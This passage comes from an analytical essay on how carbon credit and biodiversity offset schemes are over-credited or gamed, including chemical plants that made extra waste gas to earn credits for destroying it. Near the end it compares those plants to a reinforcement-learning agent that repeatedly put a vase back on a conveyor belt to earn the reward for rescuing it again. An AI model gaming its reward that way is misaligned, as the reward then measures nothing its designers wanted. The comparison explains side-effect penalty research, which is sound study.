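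Better accounting rules would help where an offset meets its conditions and still leaves nature worse off. In Victoria, for example, the rules awarded landholders some credits just for joining the scheme, without any ecological gain. New South Wales let seedlings offset the loss of old trees, and it assumed a rate of decline that gave every averted-loss offset too much credit. Better accounting would not make parrots use nest boxes or give regulators more inspectors.

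The evaluations measured what happened to the vegetation, not what developers believed, so they don't prove that developers set out to deceive anyone. Developers do have an incentive to exaggerate the danger to a site. But in New South Wales the inflated rate was part of the policy, so a developer could follow the rules honestly and still provide too little. A landowner in Victoria who offered woodland that was never at risk may have sincerely wanted to protect it. In Madagascar, the company assumed a lower rate of deforestation than the researchers later estimated, even though a higher rate would have made its offsets look better.

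## Field evaluations: did carbon credits stand for real reductions?

Carbon credits avoid one weakness of biodiversity offsets, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it. But credits still depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the project, and that estimate has often been badly wrong.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, covering 972 million credits, or about a fifth of all those the main crediting programs had issued. They estimated that only about 16% of these credits represented real emission reductions.

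### The offset achievement ratio

Probst and colleagues divided the reduction that a project achieved by the number of credits it received:

**offset achievement ratio = A × I / C, where I = B − (P + L)**

C is the number of credits, each representing one tonne, and I is the reduction in tonnes. B is the emissions expected without the project, and P is the emissions with it. L is leakage, the emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next forest. A is additionality, which is 1 if the project needed the credit money and 0 if it didn't.

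Suppose a project receives 100 credits. Emissions would have been 150 tonnes without the project and are 90 tonnes with it, plus 10 tonnes of leakage. The reduction is 150 − (90 + 10) = 50 tonnes, so the ratio is 50%. If the project would have gone ahead without credits, A is 0 and so is the ratio.

| Project type | Offset achievement ratio |
|---|---|
| **Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas** | 68% |
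| **Avoided deforestation** | 25% |
| **Destroying SF6, another industrial gas** | 16% |
| **Fuel-efficient cookstoves** | 11% |
| **Wind power in China** | No significant reduction, counted as 0% |
| **Improved forest management in the United States** | No significant reduction, counted as 0% |

The evidence covers a narrow range of projects, since 1,966 of the 2,346 are wind farms in China and India. Counting the two non-significant results as zero may slightly understate the real reductions, because a study can miss a small reduction. But none of the studies checked everything that could inflate the credits. For example, the cookstove studies didn't examine additionality or leakage, and the 16% doesn't account for protected forests that later burn down. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of some project types, such as capturing gas from landfills, so the figure doesn't describe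 the whole market.

### How researchers built their comparisons

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy comparison because earlier differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. In one of the 14 studies, Aung and colleagues randomly chose 96 of 187 households in India to receive efficient stoves. These households used about as much wood as the others. Forty percent of them kept using their old stoves as well, and the researchers suspected that some were cooking larger meals. The result comes from a single project.

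Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits for 51 stove projects, replacing the developers' assumptions, such as how often people used the new stove, with values from published research. Many developers had relied on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants to hear. Recalculating credits can cover far more projects than a trial can, but it doesn't measure what the households in each project did.

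Chan and Huenteler compared Chinese wind farms that sold credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program, with farms built without credit revenue. They found no significant evidence that the farms selling credits were less financially viable. This suggests that the program mostly paid for farms that didn't need its help, though the comparison doesn't show which farms, if any, needed it.

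Forest researchers usually compare a project with similar unprotected land. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) used synthetic control in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. For each project, they selected areas in the same country with similar terrain and tree cover, then weighted them so that their combined clearing matched the project's in the years before the project started. If the project later had less clearing than the weighted areas, they credited it with the difference.

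The method assumes that the project area and the comparison areas would have kept changing in the same way without the project. If someone builds a road beside the project but not beside the comparison areas, the project may prevent a lot of clearing and still appear to have done nothing.

### How a forecast becomes credits

REDD+ projects (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) sell credits for avoiding deforestation. Most of the projects studied followed rules approved by Verra, which runs the largest voluntary crediting program. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) explains how developers applied those rules.

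The developer chooses a reference region, a larger area that is supposed to face similar threats, and measures how much forest the region lost over about the past 10 years. The developer then extends the average or the trend into the future and works out the project's share. Some rules apply the region's rate to the project. Others use a computer model to map which patches of the region are most at risk, and the baseline includes only the predicted clearing inside the project.

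Take an invented project of 100,000 hectares, where each hectare stores 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The reference region has been losing 1% of its forest a year, so the developer forecasts that the project would lose 1,000 hectares in its first year. Satellite images later show that it lost 300. An auditor checks the figures, and the developer receives credits for the other 700 hectares. (Real projects also subtract leakage and set some credits aside in case of fire.)

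An independent researcher then finds unprotected forest that actually resembles the project in terrain, tree cover and distance from towns. That forest lost only 0.4% of its area that year, which would be 400 hectares in a forest the size of the project.

| | Developer's forecast | Similar unprotected forest |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearing expected without the project** | 1,000 hectares | 400 hectares |
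| **Clearing observed in the project** | 300 hectares | 300 hectares |
| **Clearing avoided** | 700 hectares | 100 hectares |
| **Emissions avoided** | 350,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |

The offset achievement ratio is 50,000/350,000, or about 14%. The project did reduce clearing by a quarter, but if it had done nothing and lost 400 hectares, it would still have received credits for 600, so most of its credits came from the forecast rather than from reduced clearing. A company that uses all 350,000 credits to cover its own emissions has compensated for only a seventh of those emissions.

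The researcher's result is also sensitive to small errors. If the similar forest had lost 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the real saving would have doubled to 200 hectares and the ratio would have risen to 29%. This helps explain why researchers disagree about individual projects. Probst and colleagues compared two teams' estimates for the same 26 forest projects and found a correlation of only 0.4. But one team put the overall ratio at 10.5% and the other at 18.5%, so both found that most of the credits did not represent real reductions.

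### Forest evaluations up to 2026

Newer evaluations are kinder to the projects, though not always to their credits.

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects, some with several separate sites. According to a summary from iDiv, a German biodiversity research center with a co-author on the study, 32% of the sites lost significantly less forest than their comparison areas, while 17% lost more.

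Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. On average across these evaluations, 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). This ratio falls to about 4.0 without the nine projects that issued the most credits.

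Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) give the most favorable recent estimate in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. They estimated that the 23 projects whose claims they could check had saved 31,822 hectares of forest. The projects had claimed 123,099 hectares, or 3.9 times as much. Five of the 23 had claimed less than they achieved.

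| Evaluation | Projects in the calculation | Share of claimed reductions judged real |
|---|---|---|
| **West and colleagues, 2023** | 18 | 6% |
| **Probst and colleagues, 2024** | 48 | 25% |
| **Tang and colleagues, 2025** | 48 | 13% |
| **Swinfield and colleagues, 2026** | 44 | 9% |
| **Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026** | 23 | 26% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are based on credits and others on hectares. They also aren't five independent confirmations, because Swinfield's team included results from Tang's and Guizar-Coutiño's teams, and several researchers worked on more than one of the studies. Still, the range is fairly narrow given how differently the teams chose their comparison land, and even by the highest estimate, about three-quarters of the claimed reductions were unsupported.

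Julia Jones, a co-author of both 2026 studies, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'." That distinction is fair to the people protecting the forest, and the invented project above fits it. But it doesn't help the climate if a buyer has already used credits that stood for no real reduction. West and colleagues found that buyers had used 14.6 million credits from the projects in their sample, but those projects had probably avoided only about 5.5 million tonnes of emissions.

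### What the registry and its allies replied

Verra and several forest-credit companies rejected the 2023 results. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the study covered only about a quarter of its registered forest projects and compared them with land hundreds of kilometers away. It adds that researchers who choose their own comparison areas can cherry-pick too. That is true, but unlike developers and certifiers, independent researchers don't earn more when more credits are issued.

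The most detailed reply came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard. They showed that some of the comparison areas were poor matches for the projects. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest that was due for logging. Of its four comparison areas, three were mostly savanna, and none was in a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one step from the procedure for choosing comparison areas, the results for seven sites reversed. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 hectares more than its comparison.

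These are good reasons to distrust the 2023 findings on single projects, but they don't show that the credits as a whole stood for real reductions. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors, one of which was using the number of credits developers had forecast instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they agreed was "still far from 100%." They recommended matching small squares of forest instead of whole project areas. Swinfield and colleagues included evaluations that did this and still found heavy over-crediting.

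Their objection to the satellite data is harder to dismiss. Suppose a satellite map detects a share R<sub>d</sub> of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R<sub>f</sub> of standing forest as cleared. The measured difference in clearing between two sites of equal size is then the true difference multiplied by (R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>f</sub>). Mitchard and colleagues put this factor at 0.83 − 0.002 ≈ 0.83 in wet tropical forest, so correcting for it would raise the 9.8% figure only to about 12%. In the drier parts of Africa, they put it at 0.19 − 0.08 = 0.11, so a project there that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped only 11% of it.

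Swinfield and colleagues tested whether global satellite maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. In 36 project areas, their global map showed median clearing of 0.26% a year, compared with the 0.17% developers had reported. When they counted only lasting clearance, the two sources didn't differ significantly. But their map covers humid forest and isn't the one West and colleagues had used, so the test answers the objection for rainforest but leaves it open for dry African woodland.

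Critics also argued that researchers overlook local threats that satellites can't see, such as disputes over land ownership. If developers choose forests because of those threats, the comparison land is too safe and the projects look worse than they are. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how much a hidden factor like this could change the results. The strongest factor they could measure was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town. If a hidden factor were equally strong, 10 of the 23 projects would have achieved what they claimed, up from five. The number would rise to 15 if the factor were twice as strong, and to 17 if it were three times as strong.

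Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues consider a factor that strong implausible, since nobody has identified one. The argument depends on that judgment, because such a factor could explain the gaps for most of the projects. The argument is most convincing for the projects with the largest gaps, which even a factor three times as strong as accessibility couldn't explain.

Some developers have since accepted in principle that forecasts should be checked afterward. Pauly and colleagues from forest-credit companies and a conservation group (2024) proposed their own comparisons for doing this. Verra has also replaced the rules for these projects. The first credits under the new rules were close to being issued in April 2026, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026).

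### Which causes are gaming

Some projects would have gone ahead without credits. Wind farms earn most of their money by selling electricity, so income from credits seldom decides whether a company builds one. These turbines do produce clean power, and the developer may have reported every figure accurately, but the program was wrong to accept the project. The developer is gaming the program if it misrepresents its finances to make the project look as if it needs income from credits.

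Other projects received credits because their land already held more carbon than average. In California's forest program, landowners earn credits for storing more carbon than a baseline, often the regional average for that type of forest. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes per hectare. An owner whose trees already hold 130 can earn credits for the extra 30 without changing anything, while an owner with 70 has little reason to join. Stapp and colleagues, whose study Probst and colleagues included, examined 90 projects under this program and found that the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades. An owner who picks land because it already exceeds the baseline is gaming the program, but an owner who simply likes old trees receives the same credits, so the over-crediting would occur even if nobody tried to exploit the rule.

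The clearest opportunity for gaming is the choice of baseline or data. West, Bomfim and Haya recalculated the baseline of each of four real projects in seven ways, using the main options in Verra's rules. The table shows the total clearing that each baseline predicted.

| Project | Lowest recalculated baseline | Highest recalculated baseline | Developer's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | 363 hectares | 8,713 hectares | 4,547 hectares |
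| **Colombia** | 931 hectares | 3,166 hectares | 8,735 hectares |
| **Democratic Republic of the Congo** | 11,271 hectares | 60,512 hectares | 66,896 hectares |
| **Peru** | 3,092 hectares | 77,943 hectares | 26,528 hectares |

Of the 28 recalculated baselines, 23 were lower than the developer's, partly because of differences in the data. A developer who compared the options and chose one because it yielded more credits would be gaming the rules, even without breaking them. However, the developers in Brazil and Peru apparently could have claimed far more than they did, so it seems that not everyone chose the highest number available.

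Swinfield and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the reference region and the forecast on over-crediting in 17 projects. The reference regions were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with. In one Peruvian case, the average travel time was about 14 hours to the reference region and more than 25 to the project. Replacing the researchers' comparison land with the developers' reference regions accounted for 57% of the over-crediting, and forecasting methods for about 78%. The total exceeds 100% because the developers' maps probably recorded less clearing in the reference regions, which offset part of the excess. These shares are rough because the sample was so small.

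A remote project could differ from an accessible reference region because the developer chose a safe site, a threatened comparison, or both. West and colleagues also suggest innocent explanations for the inflated forecasts. Developers may have trusted alarming past trends, and the rules usually fixed a baseline for 10 years even if the threat faded. Readers can't tell from a final baseline which alternatives the developer considered or why it rejected them. Chemical plants provide clearer evidence of gaming, because some produced more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it.

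## Plant records: factories that made waste gas to be paid for destroying it

Chemical plants record how much waste gas they make and destroy, so researchers can compare periods when a plant earned carbon credits for extra waste with periods when it didn't. Researchers don't have to find a similar plant elsewhere for the comparison.

### When the waste is worth more than the product

The best-documented gas is HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Factories in developing countries commonly released HFC-23 into the air. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty behind the Clean Development Mechanism, counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn about 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

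Destroying the gas costs between $0.20 and $0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) technical paper *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011). Credits sold for far more, with those from Russian plants priced at over €20 in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

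The table shows what a plant could earn from the waste for every tonne of refrigerant it made, assuming a modest credit price of $10 and a destruction cost of $0.50 per credit. The waste rate is the weight of HFC-23 as a share of the weight of refrigerant.

| | 3% waste rate | 4% waste rate |
|---|---|---|
| **HFC-23 made and destroyed** | 30 kg | 40 kg |
| **Credits earned** | 351 | 468 |
| **Income from credits** | $3,510 | $4,680 |
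| **Cost of destruction** | $176 | $234 |
| **Profit from the waste** | $3,334 | $4,446 |

The refrigerant sold for $1,000 to $4,000 a tonne in the UNFCCC's examples, so the waste could be worth more than the product. Letting the waste rate rise from 3% to 4% would bring in about $1,110 more per tonne of refrigerant. The extra 10 kilograms of waste would use up raw material that could have made about 12 kilograms of refrigerant, worth $50 at most.

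An operator could also earn more by making refrigerant that nobody wanted. The UNFCCC paper raises the possibility that a plant would release the surplus into the air, where it would damage the ozone layer and warm the climate.

Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the harm from making extra HFC-23 and destroying it comes from the credits. The extra gas never reaches the air, so it does not warm the climate directly. Suppose a plant would have released waste gas equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Once it can earn credits, it makes 300 tonnes' worth and destroys all of it. The plant's emissions fall by 100 tonnes, but it sells 300 credits, and the buyers use them to emit 300 tonnes more than they otherwise could. Total emissions rise by 200 tonnes.

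### Limits that became targets

The board that ran the Clean Development Mechanism saw this danger and limited what a plant could claim. Only existing plants could join. A plant could claim for the waste from no more refrigerant than it had made in its best year during a reference period between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate it could claim was capped at 3% or the lowest rate it had achieved in that period, whichever was lower. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes in its best year and had a lowest waste rate of 2.8% could therefore claim for at most 280 tonnes of HFC-23 a year.

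Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined the records of registered projects and found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Their total refrigerant production also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules.

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that one Chinese plant sharply reduced or even stopped production once it could earn no more credits in a crediting period, and that a plant in Mexico behaved similarly. Falling demand is an unlikely explanation, since demand would have had to collapse just as the credits ran out. The crediting limits held down the number of credits, but they also gave operators a reason to keep producing until they reached them.

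Operators may also have influenced the limits. Munnings and colleagues point out that the HFC-23 program became public in 2003, but the reference period ran through 2004. A manager who increased output or waste in that last year or so could earn more credits for years afterward. They cite earlier evidence that plants did this. But higher output alone doesn't prove gaming, because demand was also growing quickly. According to UNFCCC figures, developing countries' use of the refrigerant tripled between 2000 and 2005.

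The limit on the waste rate seems to have prevented a general rise. Across the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, the average rate was 3.2% in 2002, before the owners knew about the program, and 2.83% in 2012. The 2012 rate was still about twice the 1.37% that one large plant in a developed country had achieved. Plants had little reason to lower it, because a lower rate meant fewer credits.

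Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better estimates of the baseline would not solve the problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer can build a plant that emits 100 tonnes, or 10 tonnes with equipment to destroy the waste. If the developer couldn't sell credits, it would choose another business that emits 5. Once the plant exists, the board must either pay for the equipment or let the plant emit 100 tonnes, so it pays. The developer expects this and builds the plant, so emissions are 10 tonnes instead of 5. The board might threaten not to pay, but the developer has no reason to believe it.

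The board's ban on paying new plants is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But the ban also had a drawback. The UNFCCC paper cites atmospheric measurements and production data suggesting that new plants were still releasing substantial amounts of HFC-23 in 2007 and 2008.

In November 2011 the board replaced the 3% ceiling with a benchmark of 1%. Waste rates are typically between 1.5% and 4%, so a plant would earn no extra credits by raising its rate. It would still gain by making more refrigerant, up to the limit on output, because each tonne would bring it 117 credits, worth $1,170 at $10 per credit. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, therefore objected in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* that the change fell far short of removing the incentive. Plants already in the program also kept their old rules until their crediting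 periods ended.

According to Carbon Market Watch's *The Latest on HFC-23* (2011), an earlier draft of the new rules let a company claim at a rate of 1.2% instead of 1% if it also destroyed the gas from production lines that were too new to earn credits.

### What happened when Russian plants dropped the limits

Joint Implementation was the Kyoto Protocol's other crediting program, for projects in countries with their own emission targets. A host government could approve projects and issue credits itself, and only 3% of the credits came from projects with international oversight. Russia also had far more emission allowances than it needed, so it lost little by issuing too many credits.

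Two Russian sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, joined the program. Both produced HFC-23 as waste and made SF6, an insulating gas for electrical equipment, some of which escapes during production. The Kyoto rules counted each tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, set out when the rules and the amounts of waste changed.

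| Project | Limits on creditable waste | When waste rose |
|---|---|---|
| **KCKK Polymer, HFC-23 and SF6** | Applied to 2008 and 2009; removed in June 2011, backdated to January 2010 | From the second quarter of 2011 |
| **HaloPolymer Perm, HFC-23** | Applied to 2008 and 2009; removed in June 2011, backdated to January 2010 | From the second quarter of 2011 |
| **HaloPolymer Perm, SF6** | None; approved in 2011–12, with credits backdated to January 2008 | From 2008, when destruction began |

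Some news reports date the increase from 2010, apparently because the new rules applied from that year. According to *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015), the plants' operators removed the limits themselves.

Waste then rose well above any level in the plants' histories or forecasts. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates rather than growing sales. Kollmuss and colleagues report that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all credits issued for the periods without limits.

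This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different plants, because the same factories, with the same owners, changed what they did when the rule changed. The increase also appeared for both gases at once. The projects passed the usual additionality test, since the operators had no other financial reason to destroy the gas, so a project can pass that test and still earn credits for waste it created.

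The most widely quoted figure, from the Perm SF6 plant, is less certain. Waste there was 16.9% of useful output between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2% before. The project's own design document, HaloPolymer Perm (2011), instead reports that the plant had always lost about 20% of its output, within a range of 13% to 30%. If that were true, 16.9% would not be an increase.

But according to the same document, the company had never directly measured this waste before the project. It decided to seek credits in March 2007 and planned to collect its "historical" data over the first three years of the project, when more waste would mean more credits. The company's claim also conflicts with Russia's national inventory, which reported only 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions in 2007. The document estimates that the project prevented about 2.35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2008, or 98 tonnes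 of SF6. The inventory has problems too, since it didn't show the fall in HFC-23 emissions that the other projects should have caused. The 2% is therefore uncertain, but the company's 20% has even less evidence to support it.

An independent auditor was supposed to catch such problems. For its *Determination of the SF6 destruction at JSC "HaloPolymer Perm"* (2011), Bureau Veritas Certification interviewed the company by teleconference. It asked for 26 corrections, including a source for the plant's geographical coordinates, but accepted the baseline.

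The two older projects had similar problems. The original project documents stated that the plants were already destroying some HFC-23 before the projects began, and one auditing firm confirmed this. In 2011 the operators declared that the plants had destroyed none, and Bureau Veritas confirmed that. In some periods the plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made, which the auditor did not question. Some of the extra waste may therefore never have been made. If so, the credits would have been just as worthless, but the plants would have been misreporting their waste instead of making more of it.

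None of this proves what the managers intended. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that the researchers "can not prove the fraud" and could only point to the timing. A Russian expert, Michael Yulkin, disputed the findings. But investors had noticed something odd at the time. The Moscow Times (2011) reported no suggestion of impropriety, but it did report that HaloPolymer had received far more credits than the 7.5 million it had expected for 2008 to 2012.

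### Did too few credits make up for too many?

The plants in the Clean Development Mechanism kept their limits, so they may have done less damage. Munnings and colleagues argue that critics counted only the excess credits. The limits stayed fixed for years while the industry grew, so a plant might also have destroyed, without credit, gas that it would otherwise have released.

They compared each plant's creditable emissions with three projections of what it would have released without the program. The table gives the totals in tonnes of HFC-23 for the 12 plants (11 in China and one in Mexico) from 2006 to 2013.

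| Projection without the program | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low: plants gradually install destruction equipment anyway** | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| **Intermediate: modest growth until 2008, then none** | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| **High: steady growth, no destruction equipment** | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues conclude that the errors probably canceled out. But they cancel out only in the intermediate projection, whose growth rate came from one expert's suggestion about what a single plant might do. The low projection implies about 118 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent, and the high one implies a reduction of 503 million tonnes.

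Neither the low nor the high projection is convincing. The low projection assumes that plants would have installed the equipment without credits, yet Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did. The high projection uses the whole industry's growth rate, including new plants that couldn't join the program, so it probably exaggerates what 12 older plants would have released. The intermediate projection avoids both problems but still isn't accurate enough to establish a near-perfect balance. If the Chinese and Mexican plants that cut production after reaching their limits would have closed without credits, the same projection gives a net increase of 2,736 tonnes.

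The calculation also doesn't account for customers switching suppliers. When a plant stopped making refrigerant because its credits had run out, its customers may have bought from a newer plant that released its waste gas. Some of the uncredited reductions would then be emissions that had moved to other plants.

The study shows that plants can game the rules while the total stays roughly fair. Adding up the errors is reasonable here, because a tonne of HFC-23 does the same damage whichever plant releases it. But the total is a poor measure of how the plants behaved. Even in the balanced projection, credits for 5,926 tonnes represented no real reduction. The balanced total is also not an excuse for the Russian projects, which had removed the limits that kept the number of credits down.

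### Why nitric acid plants did better

Nitric acid is used to make fertilizers and explosives, and producing it releases nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas. Joint Implementation registered 41 projects to destroy this gas, almost all in the European Union. Of the program's six largest project types, Kollmuss and colleagues rated only this one high for overall integrity. They thought the projects had probably delivered real reductions and that serious over-crediting was unlikely.

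The operators could still make a large profit on each credit. Destroying nitrous oxide cost an average of €0.89 or €3.18 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on the method, and credits sold for much more than that for most of the period. But a plant earned few credits for each tonne of acid. Cutting emissions by 6 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid could earn about two credits, since the Kyoto rules counted the gas as 310 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. That was too little to justify making unwanted nitric acid, whereas a refrigerant plant with a 3% waste rate earned 351 credits per tonne of product.

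Most Western European governments also used a strict benchmark of 1.85 to 2.5 kilograms per tonne of acid, taken from European Union guidance on the best available techniques. Under a benchmark of 2.5, a plant that cut its emissions from 7 kilograms to 1 would earn credits for only 1.5 of the 6 kilograms saved. It would have earned no more by first raising its emissions to 9 kilograms. One German operator sued for a baseline of 4.5 kilograms and lost.

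The benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because Bulgaria, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Sweden together issued about 80% of the nitric acid credits. Sweden and the Eastern European countries mostly based their baselines on past emissions, and used values from about 4 to more than 13 kilograms. A baseline set from past measurements doesn't reward a plant for making more waste later, but it does give the operator a reason to put off improvements until after the measurements. Over-crediting could also happen by accident. A plant releases more nitrous oxide as its catalyst ages, so the baseline depends on when emissions are measured. Most projects measured over a full production cycle, but at least one in Bulgaria used short tests, usually lasting a few days.

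The high rating is therefore best supported for Western Europe, where the projects probably received too few credits. In Eastern Europe, the rating depends more on the small number of credits per tonne of acid and on the fact that few plants would have destroyed the gas so early without the credits.

### Creating a problem is not the same as undoing

The refrigerant plants closely resemble the agent in Krakovna's first version of the conveyor-belt world, which kept putting the vase back on the belt to rescue it again for another 50 points. Both were rewarded each time they fixed a problem, and they lost little or nothing by creating it.

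The plants gained by raising the baseline, because the crediting rules assumed that a plant would otherwise have released all the waste gas it made. This differs from undoing work to avoid a penalty. An agent that rescues a vase and then returns it to the belt because of the inaction baseline destroys the benefit it was rewarded for, whereas the plants did not reverse the destruction of the gas they burned.

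An agent can't raise an inaction baseline this way, because the baseline never includes a mess the agent makes. Cleaning up the mess only returns the penalty to its earlier level. An inaction baseline would have stopped the plants from profiting from extra waste gas, if anyone had been able to measure that baseline.

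## Which accounting designs resisted gaming

Nobody can observe what would have happened at a factory or in a forest without credits, so offset programs have tried other ways to make their accounting harder to game. Six of these designs have rough counterparts in side-effect penalties.

The evidence for these designs falls into three grades. Measured outcomes are comparisons of results with and without a design, or with more and less of it. Case studies are accounts of particular schemes that went wrong where the design was missing. Argument alone means nobody has checked whether the design works. The evidence for the limits on creditable waste gas at the Russian plants meets the highest standard, because waste rose when the limits were removed. The evidence for each of the six designs below is weaker.

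### A fixed baseline instead of a forecast

The gain from an averted-loss offset depends on a forecast of decline. Gordon, Bull, Wilcox and Maron argued in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (2015) that this gives people a reason to manipulate that forecast. Citing that paper, Maron and colleagues add that a developer can exaggerate the danger to one site as well as the general decline.

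Suppose a developer must offset the clearing of 20 hectares of forest by protecting forest elsewhere. If the baseline, meaning the assumed loss of forest without protection, is 10%, the developer must protect 200 hectares. If it is 40%, protecting 50 hectares is enough. When the true figure is 10%, those 50 hectares save only 5, and the region ends up 15 hectares short. The OECD chapter *Biodiversity offsets* notes that the same offset can count as a net loss, no net loss or a net gain depending only on the baseline.

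A fixed baseline requires no forecast, because it compares the development site and the offset site with their condition before the development. Protecting an existing forest earns no credit, however likely its loss was predicted to be, so the developer has to create or improve habitat. South Africa, Australia's Northern Territory and England all require results to be measured this way. According to Maron and colleagues, English policymakers chose this method after studying the failures of averted-loss offsets in Australia.

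The main evidence for a fixed baseline is what went wrong with forecasts in New South Wales and Victoria, so this design belongs in the case-study grade. Those failures don't show that habitat in England has improved.

A fixed baseline can also give credit for recovery that would have happened anyway. Suppose a field worth 10 units today would rise to 14 if the owner left it alone and shrubs grew back. If the owner's work brings it to 15, a fixed baseline credits 5 units, but only 1 is additional. The Victorian study found a milder version of this, as its estimate of the gain from regrowth roughly halved when the comparison land belonged to owners with similar plans. A scheme with a fixed baseline therefore still needs a separate test of additionality.

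The larger drawback of a fixed baseline is that it gives no credit for preventing destruction. The mine in Madagascar prevented a good deal of clearing, but its offsets would have received no credit because the region still had less forest than before. In *Aligning ecological compensation policies with the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework*, Simmonds, von Hase and colleagues favour measuring gains against a fixed baseline because averted losses can't produce an overall increase in nature. They still see an important role for averting losses where nature is disappearing fast.

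The counterpart in a side-effect penalty is the starting-state baseline, which led agents to take a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt so that it wouldn't be eaten. Offset schemes mostly avoid this kind of interference because they hold a developer responsible for only two sites, while the agent's penalty covered every change in its environment.

### England's scheme in 2026

English law has required most larger developments to achieve the 10% gain since February 2024, and most small ones since April 2024. The requirement took effect for major infrastructure projects on 2 November 2026, as BusinessGreen's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) reported.

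The government has been exempting smaller developments. Since 6 August, sites of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt unless the work harms a priority habitat, meaning one on a statutory list, according to *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) from Defra, the environment department. Temporary developments are exempt on the same condition if the developer restores the land within five years. The government expects the size threshold alone to exempt about half of residential planning permissions, according to *What's ahead for BNG* from the law firm Irwin Mitchell. In October the government announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, objects in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) that this exemption will apply whatever a site's value to nature.

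These sites account for half of all permissions but less than half of the damage, because they are the smallest. Defra argues that regulators should concentrate on larger developments, which do the most harm. But the government's independent scrutiny body gave the impact assessment for the 0.2-hectare rule its lowest rating, partly because nobody had reviewed how the original policy for small sites had worked. CIEEM, the ecologists' professional body, reports that criticism in *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026).

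CIEEM also objects to an older loophole that lets developers decide for themselves that a project's effect on habitat is negligible and skip the requirement without an independent check. In August, the government closed one exemption, for small self-build projects, after complaints that it was hard to enforce.

A size threshold also creates a loophole. Defra measures a site by the boundary line on the planning application, so a developer could draw the line more tightly, or split a 0.38-hectare site into two applications of 0.19 hectares. When Defra announced the threshold, readers asked whether a developer could withdraw an application and resubmit it after 6 August. Officials declined to advise on individual cases and suggested asking a lawyer or the local authority.

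All of this keeps damage out of the accounts altogether without falsifying the baseline. Such omissions are also a likely reason why Florida kept losing wetland while its wetland banks were restoring it. Maron and colleagues cite the explanation that offset policies improve slowly because the affected industries organise against proposed rules that would make developers pay the full cost of their damage. England's exemptions fit that explanation, though relief for small builders is a reasonable aim in itself.

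Local authorities have also faced pressure over the percentage. In national planning policy published in August 2026, the government told them not to require gains above 10% in their local plans. The rewilding organisation Lifescape threatened legal action, and reported in November that the government had confirmed local authorities could still aim higher.

### Multipliers

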